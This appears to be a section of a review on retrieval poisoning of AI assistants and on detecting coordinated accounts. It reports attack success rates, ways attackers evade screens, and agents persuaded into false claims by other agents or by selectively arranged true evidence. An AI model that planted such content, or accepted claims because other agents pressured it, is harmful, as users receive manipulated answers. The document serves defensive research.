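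Models can do much better when they examine a skill's contents. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a language model judged 78 malicious agent skills and 22 harmless ones this way and classified all 100 correctly. VirusTotal flagged none of the 19 malicious skills that attacked through written instructions, which conventional scanners are not designed to recognize. The model's perfect score comes from the system's own developers, and with only 22 harmless skills, a false alarm rate of one in ten could easily have gone unnoticed. The models in the SearchGEO test had no skill file to read, which should itself have stopped them from giving an install command.

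## Repetition, voting and clustering of retrieved passages

Several passages an assistant retrieves may have the same author. Researchers have tried to correct for this by training models to ignore repetition, having them read each passage alone, and removing passages that resemble one another. Most of their tests use factual questions with known answers instead of questions about software, because this makes errors easy to count.

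### When a repeated claim beats a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handle conflicts between sources. The questions were about invented things, such as people, buildings and products, so the models could not answer from memory. Each model read two small tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between them. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

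Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and government agencies ranked highest overall. All the models also tended to favour social media accounts with more followers, but an operator can buy followers, like GitHub stars.

The researchers then put one government table up against social media users in three ways.

| Evidence against the government table | Average shift in the models' preference |
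|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice was enough to make every model favour the social media answer. Whether the second copy came from a new person hardly mattered, and a second supporter had little effect unless the text appeared again. An assistant that weighed sources by their independence would do nearly the opposite. Most of the people in Yousif and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake.

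### Training a model to ignore repetition

Telling the models to disregard repetition was not enough, so the researchers tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They made two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and left one unchanged. The unchanged copy read each pair of tables once. The other copy read the same pair, and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training pushed it to give the unchanged copy's answer in both cases, by minimizing

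L = 0.2 × D(unchanged, no repeat ‖ trained, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(unchanged, no repeat ‖ trained, repeat).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The term with the larger weight trains the model to ignore the repeated table, and the term with the smaller weight preserves the model's existing preferences between sources.

The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility. When a table without a source appeared twice against a government table, the effect of the repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, which the paper's abstract reports as a 79.2% reduction. The model's preference for the government table when nothing was repeated also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples included only newspapers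 and private individuals, so the correction carried over to new kinds of source. But the researchers trained only one model, which is far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

The correction also doesn't teach a model to recognize independent sources. After training, the model responded more similarly to two users with a table each and two users named on one table. The original models had given little weight to two users named on one table. A model trained this way might therefore discount two honest people who reached the same conclusion separately. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their experiment, but real web pages rarely repeat a claim in identical form.

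SearchGEO seems to contradict *Whose Facts Win?*, because it found that extra copies of a planted page hardly helped the attacker. The form of the answer may explain much of the difference. *Whose Facts Win?* made models choose between two answers they had no other way of telling apart, and measured small changes in probability. SearchGEO counted only written recommendations, and its model could recommend something else. SearchGEO also used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, but that can't fully explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*, rarely repeated the attacker's claim after reading copies in another experiment, where it wrote its own answers.

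### Copies and reworded passages

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests polymorphic Sybil groups, which are sets of planted passages that support the same false answer in different words. Lee and Kim had one language model write the passages and another check that they supported the false answer. They then compared groups of six reworded passages with groups of six near-copies on 500 questions. Qwen2.5-72B received ten passages each time: the six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two others.

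| Qwen2.5-72B's answer | Six near-copies | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Rewording made the model more than five times as likely to give the attacker's answer, but the near-copies reduced correct answers just as much. On the full benchmark, the same model answered 44% to 47% of questions correctly when nothing was planted. An operator who only wants to hide a warning may therefore not need to reword anything. The table probably overstates the share of other answers, because Lee and Kim required an exact match with a list of accepted wordings.

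The full benchmark covers five models and 2,982 questions. When six of the ten passages were planted, the models gave the attacker's answer 16% to 22% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both gave it about 21% of the time, but Qwen declined to answer 36% of the questions and GPT-OSS only 20%. An analyst would be better off with Qwen because it declines more often, but could not identify it as the better choice from the attack success rate alone.

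Lee and Kim also tested filters for duplicate text. One flagged two passages if at least 60% of their combined vocabulary appeared in both. It caught every group of near-copies but none of the reworded groups, largely because an early step in building the benchmark used the same 60% limit to select groups.

A filter that compares meaning did better. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

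| Similarity needed to raise an alarm | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting looks good, but its 1.8% false alarm rate is per pair of passages. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs. If the pairs were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm 56% of the time (1 − 0.982⁴⁵). They aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be far above 1.8%.

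### Reading each passage alone

An assistant can limit the influence of each retrieved passage without identifying which ones are planted. RobustRAG introduced this approach, often called isolate-then-aggregate, in 2024. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and the system then combines the answers. A persuasive planted passage can affect the answer based on it, but not how the model reads the other passages.

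Suppose the analyst asks which company makes the conversion tool, and her assistant retrieves ten passages. The planted ones name a well-known company that has nothing to do with the tool. In the simplest form of voting, the assistant gives the answer that appears in the most passages.

| Planted passages | Honest passages with the right answer | Honest passages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
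| 3 | 7 | 0 | Right answer wins, 7 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Right answer wins, 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | Planted answer wins, 3 to 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Planted answer wins, 6 to 4 |

With three planted passages, the right answer wins if the honest passages are informative. With six, it loses even if every honest passage is correct. The right answer is certain to win if it gets more votes from honest passages than any wrong answer could get from honest and planted passages combined. Any such guarantee therefore assumes that enough honest passages answer the question and that the number of planted passages retrieved is limited. Planted pages can make up most of the top ten results even if they are a small share of the web. The third row may be the most realistic for an obscure tool, because few honest people have written about the tool.

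Isolating ten passages also requires the model to generate ten answers instead of one, and prevents it from combining facts from different passages.

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested RobustRAG with five retrieved passages. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time when one of the five was planted, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Honest passages still outnumbered planted ones when two were planted, but some of the honest ones probably disagreed or lacked the answer, as in the third row of the example. Li and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, which depends on how many honest passages give useful and consistent answers.

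Overall, RobustRAG reduced attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, and it lowered accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, which answered the questions, is a small model and was not very accurate to begin with. A stronger model might get more right answers from the honest passages and so gain more from voting.

### Asking several models instead

In another kind of vote, several models read the same passages. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) first screens each document for suspicious features, then ranks the remaining documents by trust. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 then all read the surviving documents and vote on the answer.

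The researchers tested the defence on 100 factual questions, with a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and five planted documents per question. The attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it. Almost all of the improvement came from one rule in the screening stage, because every planted document repeated the user's question word for word. When the researchers left the question out and gave the documents ordinary titles, all 500 passed the screen. The attack then succeeded 56% of the time without the defence and 62% with it. On a second set of questions, it succeeded 86% of the time without the defence and 85% with it.

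This change got the attacker past the screen, but attack success without any defence fell from 79% to 56%, probably because the repeated question had helped the planted documents rank highly in the search. Mohanty and colleagues nonetheless write that the change had no downside for the attacker.

The trust ranking failed because it gave higher scores to documents that shared words with the other retrieved documents, and planted documents written to support one claim share many words. They scored higher than honest documents once they made up about 21% of the results on the main collection, and 25% and 56% on two others. This happened even though the experiment gave the ranking an unrealistic advantage by labelling the planted documents as poisoned, which lowered their trust scores.

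To study the vote itself, the researchers fixed the number of planted documents among the five that the models read.

| Planted documents out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed about as much when every document was planted as when none was. They came from three companies and had different training data, but they all read the same documents, so they had no independent evidence about the question. The unanimous tests on Gunn and colleagues' contaminated pots were misleading in the same way.

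Mohanty and colleagues overstate their result when they describe agreement as "anti-correlated" with correctness. As the number of planted documents rose from zero to four, agreement fell and errors rose, so disagreement was a weak but useful warning that the sources conflicted. The warning disappeared when the operator controlled all the sources.

Their explanation of why the defence did harm is also doubtful. When the models disagree, the system drops the least trusted documents and tries again. The researchers say that this removed honest documents. They counted this in 11 of 100 questions when no documents were planted, but in none when three or more of the five were planted. The retry rule causes trouble in normal use, but these counts don't show that it made the attack more successful.

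### Removing groups of similar passages

Li and colleagues designed a program called CoordGuard to remove groups of planted passages before the model reads them. It relies on the fact that such passages usually resemble both the question, or the search would not return them, and one another, because they support the same claim. CoordGuard measures both kinds of similarity with embeddings:

1. Calculate how similar each passage is to the question and to every other passage.
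2. Multiply the similarity of each pair by the lower of the two passages' similarities to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.8 and 0.6 to the question, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.
3. Link the pairs that score well above what is typical for that question.
4. Score each linked group by how similar its passages are to one another, how relevant they are to the question and how many there are, then select the group with the highest score.
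5. Remove that group, either every time or only when its score is unusually high.

The program needs neither the correct answer nor examples of planted text. For the cautious version of step 5, the assistant's operator first runs ordinary searches to learn which scores are normal.

Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions, with three planted passages for each. Five passages were retrieved per question from the planted and genuine ones, and about 94% of the time at least one of the five was planted. The table reports attack success for only those cases, and its last column gives the share of questions answered correctly when nothing was planted.

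| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always remove the selected group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Remove it only when the score is unusually high | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The cautious version used different embeddings from the version that always removes a group, so the comparison between them is not exact.

Always removing a group of passages is effective against attacks, but it doesn't really detect them. CoordGuard removed passages from 92% of attacked searches and 90% of honest ones, taking out about half of the passages on average. Its selection was still better than chance, since deleting the same number at random left attack success at nearly 50%.

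### False alarms on honest agreement

Honest pages about the same fact also resemble one another, and CoordGuard loses accuracy mainly by deleting them. Li and colleagues examined the honest searches where filtering had made the answer worse, and in 80% of them CoordGuard had deleted the only passages that supported the correct answer. On a second set of questions, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, so the loss depends heavily on how the honest evidence is distributed.

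Across seven kinds of embedding, CoordGuard scored a randomly chosen attacked search higher than an honest one 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one setting, with false alarms allowed on about 10% of honest searches, it flagged 51% of attacked ones.

Most of CoordGuard's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 100 of 10,000 searches were attacked, it would raise an alarm on 51 of those 100 and on about 990 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. An assistant could reasonably respond to such an alarm by searching further, but not by telling the user that someone had planted the evidence.

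CoordGuard's weakness is the reverse of RobustRAG's. It usually misses a single planted passage because the passage has no partner. When Li and colleagues varied only the number of planted passages, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Using both methods might protect an assistant better, but each reduces accuracy, and the researchers did not test them together.

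The method resisted adaptive attacks better than TriShieldRAG did. Li and colleagues gave each planted passage a different argument for the same false claim, and the attack's success rate stayed at about 14%. Choosing passages that would lower CoordGuard's score raised the success rate only from 18.0% to 21.9%. They did not test an attacker who optimizes the passages against the entire system, who might succeed more often.

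Removing planted passages doesn't always restore the right answer. On questions where the attack had originally succeeded, filtering led to the correct answer 21% of the time and to a different wrong answer 61% of the time. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked search results raised the share of correct answers to 40%. But the lower-ranked results in that test could not contain planted passages, and a real operator might have planted some there too.

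### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Similar meaning in two passages is weak evidence that they share an author, because honest pages agree about facts. Researchers who merge databases face the same problem, since many websites copy data from one another. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed detecting copying mainly from shared errors. Two careful sources often agree on the truth, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake unless one copied the other or both used the same source.

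Suppose two review pages each list ten facts about the conversion tool, such as its release date, licence and version number. An independent reviewer gets 10% of facts wrong, and each fact has 50 equally likely wrong values. A reviewer who copies takes 80% of the facts from the other page and researches the rest. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of copying for each possible result.

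| Result for one fact | Probability if independent | Probability if one copied | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
| Both wrong, same value | 0.0002 | 0.080 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than ten shared correct facts. If the pages agree on ten correct facts, the combined ratio is only about 2.3. If they agree on eight correct facts, share one mistake and differ on the last fact, the ratio is about 158. An analyst who initially put the chance of copying at 10% should raise it to 21% in the first case and 95% in the second.

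The error has to be rare. If half of the reviewers who get the release date wrong give the same wrong date, perhaps because it appears in an old press release, the ratio for sharing that date falls from 400 to about 16.

An assistant could use the result to give less weight to a page whose text was probably copied, without discarding it. Unlike deleting every group of similar passages, this would leave honest pages that agree on the truth almost unaffected.

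It is hard to know which details are wrong. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava's method estimates the true values and the copying together, using each estimate to revise the other. If planted pages outnumber honest ones, the method may initially treat the planted pages' false details as true. The honest pages would then appear to share errors, and the method might identify them as the copies.

Forum posts also contain few details to compare. "I installed it and had no problems" includes no release date or version number. The method works better on longer planted reviews, where one author might mention the same nonexistent testing laboratory on three websites. An operator who knows about the method can avoid repeating such details, but inventing different ones for every page takes more work and creates contradictions that an assistant could notice.

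### Agreement among several AI agents

When several AI agents discuss a question or check one another's work, an agent may agree with the others simply because they agree with each other. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation with other agents instructed to support a wrong answer.

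GPT-5 answered 17.6% of the questions incorrectly on its own. Its error rate rose to 36.0% when the other agents simply agreed on the wrong answer, and to 41.6% when they played different roles, such as an expert or a sceptic who gradually came to agree. Different roles caused more errors than plain agreement on 12 of the 13 models. This resembles SearchGEO's finding that distinct sources persuade more than copies, but the agents with roles also gave different arguments, so Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of apparent independence.

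Agents that answer before seeing each other's conclusions avoid this pressure, but they may still make the same mistake if they read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events. For each rumour, an AI system selected true fragments and arranged them into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. In five separate runs, a model then read the posts and wrote reports before deciding whether the posts supported the rumour.

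In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo mentioned a police officer near the start of events and later reported his death. All five agents concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. Overall, 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

A majority vote among the five agents still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge model, which read the original posts and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

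Majority voting helps only if each voter is usually right, so it would have failed here even if the agents' errors had been independent. If five independent agents each accepted 70% of the rumours, the majority would accept about 84%. The observed rates were lower, which suggests that the agents tended to accept or reject the same rumours together. The experiment can't separate the effect of the shared posts from the effect of using the same model five times.

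The rates also overstate how often the agents believed something false. The rumours in this collection were claims unconfirmed at the time, and some turned out to be true. A few of the posts also came close to stating the claim. For example, the draft text for a rumour that the gunman in Ottawa had converted to Islam mentioned reports of a conversion.

Hu and colleagues then had a program check, before an agent made its decision, whether any single post directly supported the claim. Telling the agents the result improved their accuracy by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points. The program flagged 91% of the misleading sets of posts and 4% of ordinary posts about the same events. It was much less reliable when the same system had arranged fragments around claims that were not rumours, finding direct support in only 39% of those sets. Like CoordGuard, the check would therefore cast doubt on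 many well-founded conclusions.

Agents can also publish material that other agents then retrieve. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated web where agents could search and publish. A few agents promoted an invented claim, while the others had no instructions to favour it. Whenever one of these honest agents accepted the claim, it published an article in support. A search would return articles by several authors, most of them honest, whose belief came from the same few promoters.

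Yu and colleagues found that up to 96.0% of the honest agents accepted the invented claims, and that acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped posting. The promoters' articles remained online, and the honest agents kept their own notes from earlier rounds. Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents never published articles. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings given in advance, but the lowest reported acceptance rate after an intervention was still 27.8%, down from 84.4%.

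## How investigators link several accounts to one operator

An assistant that has retrieved three posts can compare little more than their text, but investigators can examine the network addresses, histories, votes and shared links of the accounts behind them. Each of these can mislead, so most investigations combine several.

### Wikipedia's CheckUser

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes about articles by consensus, so one person with several accounts can fake a majority. An editor who suspects this presents evidence to an administrator, typically that the accounts made similar edits to the same article at nearly the same time.

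A small group of trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can add technical evidence with a tool called CheckUser. It shows the IP addresses (numbers identifying internet connections) from which an account has edited. It can also list every edit from a given address, including edits by registered users. Another clue is the user agent, a short description of itself that a browser sends to each website. If the administrator decides that one person runs the accounts, the administrator blocks them.

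A shared IP address is weak evidence that one person runs the accounts when thousands of people use it, as they may at a university. Different addresses don't prove that accounts have different owners, because one person can use several connections. User agents are easy to fake. Checkusers therefore compare the technical records with what the accounts did.

### Sockpuppets in news comments

Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, adapted Wikipedia's approach to nine communities that used the commenting service Disqus, including those of CNN, Fox News and the entertainment site A.V. Club. Disqus gave them the full record of activity, with an anonymized IP address for every post. Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets in this record, so the researchers did it by rule:

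1. Discard the 5% of addresses with the most accounts and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses.
2. Find pairs of accounts that posted from the same address, in the same discussion, within 15 minutes of each other.
3. Keep the pairs that did this in at least three discussions.
4. Merge pairs that have an account in common.

This produced 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. The rule is cautious, but it would still mistake a couple who comment on the same baseball games from home for sockpuppets, and it would miss an operator who used a separate connection for each account. It also misses accounts that people use once and abandon, which may be a serious gap when looking for planted recommendations.

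Kumar and colleagues compared the sockpuppets with ordinary users who made a similar number of posts in the same discussions. For the last two rows of the table, they compared pairs of sockpuppets with random pairs of ordinary users.

| Measure | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Posts that were replies | 65% | 51% |
| Posts that other users reported | 5% | 2.6% |
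| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |
| Comment threads in which both accounts posted | 6.57 | 0.33 |
| Votes by the two accounts on each other's posts | 9.35 | 0.40 |

The differences in writing are real but far too small to identify anyone. The differences between pairs look much more useful, but they partly reflect the labelling rule, which selected accounts that posted in the same discussions. Accounts that share more threads also have more chances to vote on each other's posts. Sockpuppet pairs had about 1.4 votes per shared thread and ordinary pairs about 1.2, so most of the gap in votes could come from sharing more threads. The direction of the votes is more informative, because the less active account in a sockpuppet pair cast an average of 14.2 votes on the other's posts and received only 4.5 in return, as one would expect if it were used to promote the main account.

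Many of these accounts did not vouch for each other. Kumar and colleagues call any account a sockpuppet if its owner has another, even if the owner hides nothing, and in 403 groups the usernames were nearly identical. Based on counts of words of agreement and disagreement in the posts, 30% of sockpuppets supported their partner, 60% were neutral and 10% argued against it. A search for accounts that always agree would miss the opponents, some of which made arguments so weak that they may have been meant to discredit the side they appeared to take.

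The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts accounts into categories, and measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sockpuppet a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary user. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.68 for identifying sockpuppets from single accounts, and 0.91 for identifying a known sockpuppet's partner from two candidates.

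This suggests that investigators should start from one suspicious account and look for others connected to it. However, the figure of 0.91 is probably too high. One of the program's clues was how many threads two accounts shared, and the labelling rule had already required them to share discussions, so the program may partly have relearned the rule.

### Recognizing an operator's writing

Writing can link accounts even if their operator uses a different internet connection for each. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tested this on the short messages in which Wikipedia's editors describe their edits. They collected 23,610 past investigations and used the 13,549 that had enough material.

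For each investigation, a model was trained on messages from the operator's most active account and from other people who had edited the same articles. It was then tested on recognizing messages from the operator's remaining accounts. Earlier studies had trained on a mixture of one operator's accounts, so their training data included any attempt to write differently on each account.

One account often provides only a few dozen short messages. Raszewski and De Kock therefore used meta-learning, which prepares a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Their method copies the model, trains the copy briefly on one investigation, and moves the original a fifth of the way towards the copy:

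θ ← θ + 0.2 (θ′ − θ)

Here θ stands for the original model's internal numbers and θ′ for the copy's. The researchers repeated this over 12,194 investigations and tested the result on the other 1,355.

| Preparation before each new investigation | AUC | Flagged messages that were the operator's | Operator's messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 60% | 70% |
| Training on all earlier messages at once | 0.63 | 51% | 75% |
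| Meta-learning | 0.79 | 69% | 71% |

Training the model on messages from all operators at once did worse than no prior training, probably because operators don't share one recognizable style. The model has to learn how a particular person writes. Even with meta-learning, nearly a third of the messages it flagged came from innocent editors.

About 24% of edits had no message to analyze. Raszewski and De Kock report that 15.56% of sockpuppets' edits were blank, compared with 8.89% of other people's. But these two figures add up to the total for all edits, so they appear to be shares of all edits rather than of each group's edits. Since about a third of the edits came from sockpuppets, the true rates are probably closer to 45% and 14%. A blank message is therefore a stronger clue than the reported figures indicate, though many honest editors leave it blank too.

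Real investigations could be harder than this test because an administrator has to distinguish sockpuppets from innocent editors who came under suspicion for resembling them, whereas the innocent editors in the test had not been accused of anything. Investigations could also be easier in one respect, because an administrator can judge an account by all its messages together, while the test scored each message separately.

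An operator can also deliberately change their writing style. This has always defeated common measures of style, and language models make it easier. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their program can't replace human investigators. They also warn that it might expose people who have good reasons for a second account, such as editors who could be in danger for writing about politics.

### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

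Votes on a Stack Overflow post earn its writer reputation points, which bring trust and extra powers on the site. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from the forums where users discuss how the site is run. They found six kinds of manipulation, and users mentioned voting rings most often. In one form, an account asks a question, its allies answer, and they all vote for one another. In another, an account votes for the same ally's posts across many threads. One complaint described students at one university who had created dozens of accounts to ask terrible questions, answer them with mostly plagiarized text and vote for the results.

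Stack Overflow doesn't publish who cast each vote, so the researchers couldn't search for mutual voting directly. They looked at who answered whose questions:

1. Select users who have answered each other's questions. There were 21,072.
2. Link two users for every answer that one gave the other.
3. Divide the network into communities with many links inside and few between them.
4. Flag a community if it has no links to outsiders and contains at least eight answers, all posted within 24 hours of the question.

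The third step uses the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m], summed over pairs in the same community.

Aᵢⱼ is the number of links between users i and j, kᵢ and kⱼ are the total number of links each has, and m is the number of links in the network. kᵢkⱼ/2m is how many links the pair would have on average if the same users had formed links at random. Q is high when communities contain many more links than random linking would produce.

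The search flagged 37 communities with 111 users. To check the result, the researchers looked at each user's public reputation history, which shows when Stack Overflow has cancelled votes. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for 73% of the flagged users. The published accuracy figures imply that it had also done this for about one in eight users in the comparison sample, so flagged users were about six times as likely to have lost votes.

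That is good evidence that the method finds suspicious groups, but its reported recall of 89% is easy to misread. Recall normally means the share of all offenders that a method finds, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated it from a small sample of unflagged users. If one in eight of the 21,072 users had lost votes, the method found only about 81 of roughly 2,600 such users, or 3%.

Cancelled votes are also imperfect proof of fraud, because Stack Overflow cancels votes when a voter's account is deleted, which can happen at the voter's own request. This is a bigger problem for the paper's second method, which flags users whose reputation rises unusually fast. That method scored as high as 87% on the same check, but the users it flags receive votes from many people, so they are more likely to lose some for innocent reasons.

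A voting ring may consist of sockpuppets or of friends with one account each, and in either case the votes are not independent judgments of the answer. The method would not have caught EstAYA G, the account that recommended pytoileur, because it answered strangers' questions.

### Similarity networks

Accounts under common control need not answer or follow one another. A more general approach links accounts that behave alike, whether or not they have any visible connection. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe how to do this with almost any trace:

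1. Choose a trace that independent people would rarely share, such as the links or images they post.
2. Discard accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
5. Inspect the clusters that remain.

StarScout's lockstep search, for example, uses the same idea with stars and their dates as the trace.

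In the third step, rare traces should count for more than common ones. This invented example shows which of four web pages each of three accounts has linked to. A page's weight is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the share of all accounts that link to it.

| Page | Accounts linking to it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular code editor | 50% | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |
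| Web framework | 20% | 1.61 | no | yes | yes |
| Database library | 10% | 2.30 | yes | no | yes |
| Obscure file converter | 0.4% | 5.52 | yes | yes | no |

Account A shares two of its three links with B and two with C. Cosine similarity, a common measure, multiplies the two accounts' weights for each page, adds up the results, and divides by √(sum of A's squared weights) × √(sum of B's squared weights). Without weights, A's similarity to both B and C is 0.67. Weighting the links raises its similarity to B to 0.89 and lowers its similarity to C to 0.33.

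The high score for A and B depends almost entirely on the file converter, which two honest users might both like. Investigators can reduce this problem by requiring more activity from each account. In a study of messages about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, Pacheco and colleagues ignored accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts.

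The method also linked accounts that repeatedly posted about cryptocurrencies on Twitter within the same half-hour. Some clusters promoted particular coins, and the prices of three coins spiked after bursts of synchronized posts. In another case, six accounts took turns using seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, while appearing to raise money for both sides.

A cluster of coordinated accounts can belong to many people rather than one operator. In a search for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags, the largest group had 404 accounts. All of them posted through an app that sent President Trump messages about gun deaths on its users' behalf, so they could easily have belonged to 404 different people who supported the cause.

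Later work has not solved this problem. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers detect coordination well but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found that some traces produced no clusters that looked inauthentic, and warns that such methods could label genuine activism as fake.

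### Whether a cluster could be a coincidence

Another weakness of keeping a fixed share of links is that some always remain, even if every account acted independently. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the strongest 0.001%, a much stricter limit than Pacheco and colleagues used. But 49,333 accounts form about 1.2 billion pairs, so if every pair were ranked, about 12,000 links would still remain.

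Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested whether the timing of each pair of accounts could be a coincidence. For each post, link or hashtag that both accounts acted on, they measured the gaps between the two accounts' actions. They then randomized the timing 100 times and counted the number of trials, r, in which the gaps were at least as short. The p-value was (r + 1)/101. They combined the pair's p-values into one value, p, and gave the pair a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts.

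The result depends on what the randomization preserves. One version kept each account's usual hours, so that two people who post in the evening would not look suspicious. Another kept each item's rise and fall in popularity, so that two people who reacted to the same breaking news would not look suspicious either. This version was less likely to mistake ordinary users for coordinated accounts, but it found no sign of coordination in half of the networks. Simpler versions found more of the real campaigns but also made ordinary users look coordinated.

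The test used 26 known influence campaigns on social media, which *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) had matched with ordinary accounts that discussed similar subjects. With one of the simpler randomizations, the search found an unusually dense group in 192 of 199 networks. The group it found contained more campaign accounts than a random selection would in only 143 networks. A dense group is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of coordination.

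The best method in the test identified campaign accounts only moderately well. Its median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.62 on its best trace and 0.40 across all traces. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39. The new method was also given the number of campaign accounts to find, which an investigator normally wouldn't know, though the earlier methods had a different advantage in how they were scored.

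Small groups are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues analyzed two fast tests for finding a hidden group of k accounts among n. At least one should work when the group's average score per pair exceeds the smaller of √n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)).

| Accounts searched | Hidden group | Average score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.8 |

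The researchers capped each pair's score at 20, so these tests could not be expected to find five accounts among 10,000, however closely their timing matched. The last row shows how much easier the task becomes if an investigator can first narrow the search to 50 accounts, such as those that have mentioned one product. That row is only a rough guide because the formulas assume large populations.

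All these results may overstate how well the methods work on operators who haven't been caught. The test could include only campaigns that somebody had already identified, and Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the accounts in those campaigns were easy to find because their operators made little effort to imitate ordinary users' timing.

### Who can see each signal

The signals differ in who can see them and in how an operator can avoid them.

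| Signal | Company running the site | Outside researcher | Assistant reading one page | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and user agent | Yes | Only if the company shares them | No | Use separate connections and devices |
| Who voted for whom | Yes | Rarely; often only totals | Totals at most | Vote for other people too |
| Who replies to whom | Yes | Usually | Only on that page | Keep the accounts apart |
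| Timing of posts | Yes | Usually | Only on that page | Spread activity out |
| Shared links and images | Yes | If the data are available | Only on that page | Vary the material |
| Writing style | Yes | Yes, given enough text | A few sentences | Rewrite the text, which AI makes easy |
| Age and history of the account | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Buy or steal an old account |

Most of these precautions have drawbacks. For example, accounts that never appear together can't agree with each other in the same thread. Rewriting is an exception because language models have made it easy. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that most detection methods depend on surface overlap such as copied text, identical links or close timing.

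An assistant could collect more evidence by opening the posters' profiles and comparing their histories, though that would take extra searches. When a site finds accounts that share an operator, it could help by publishing a warning without revealing the private data behind its decision.

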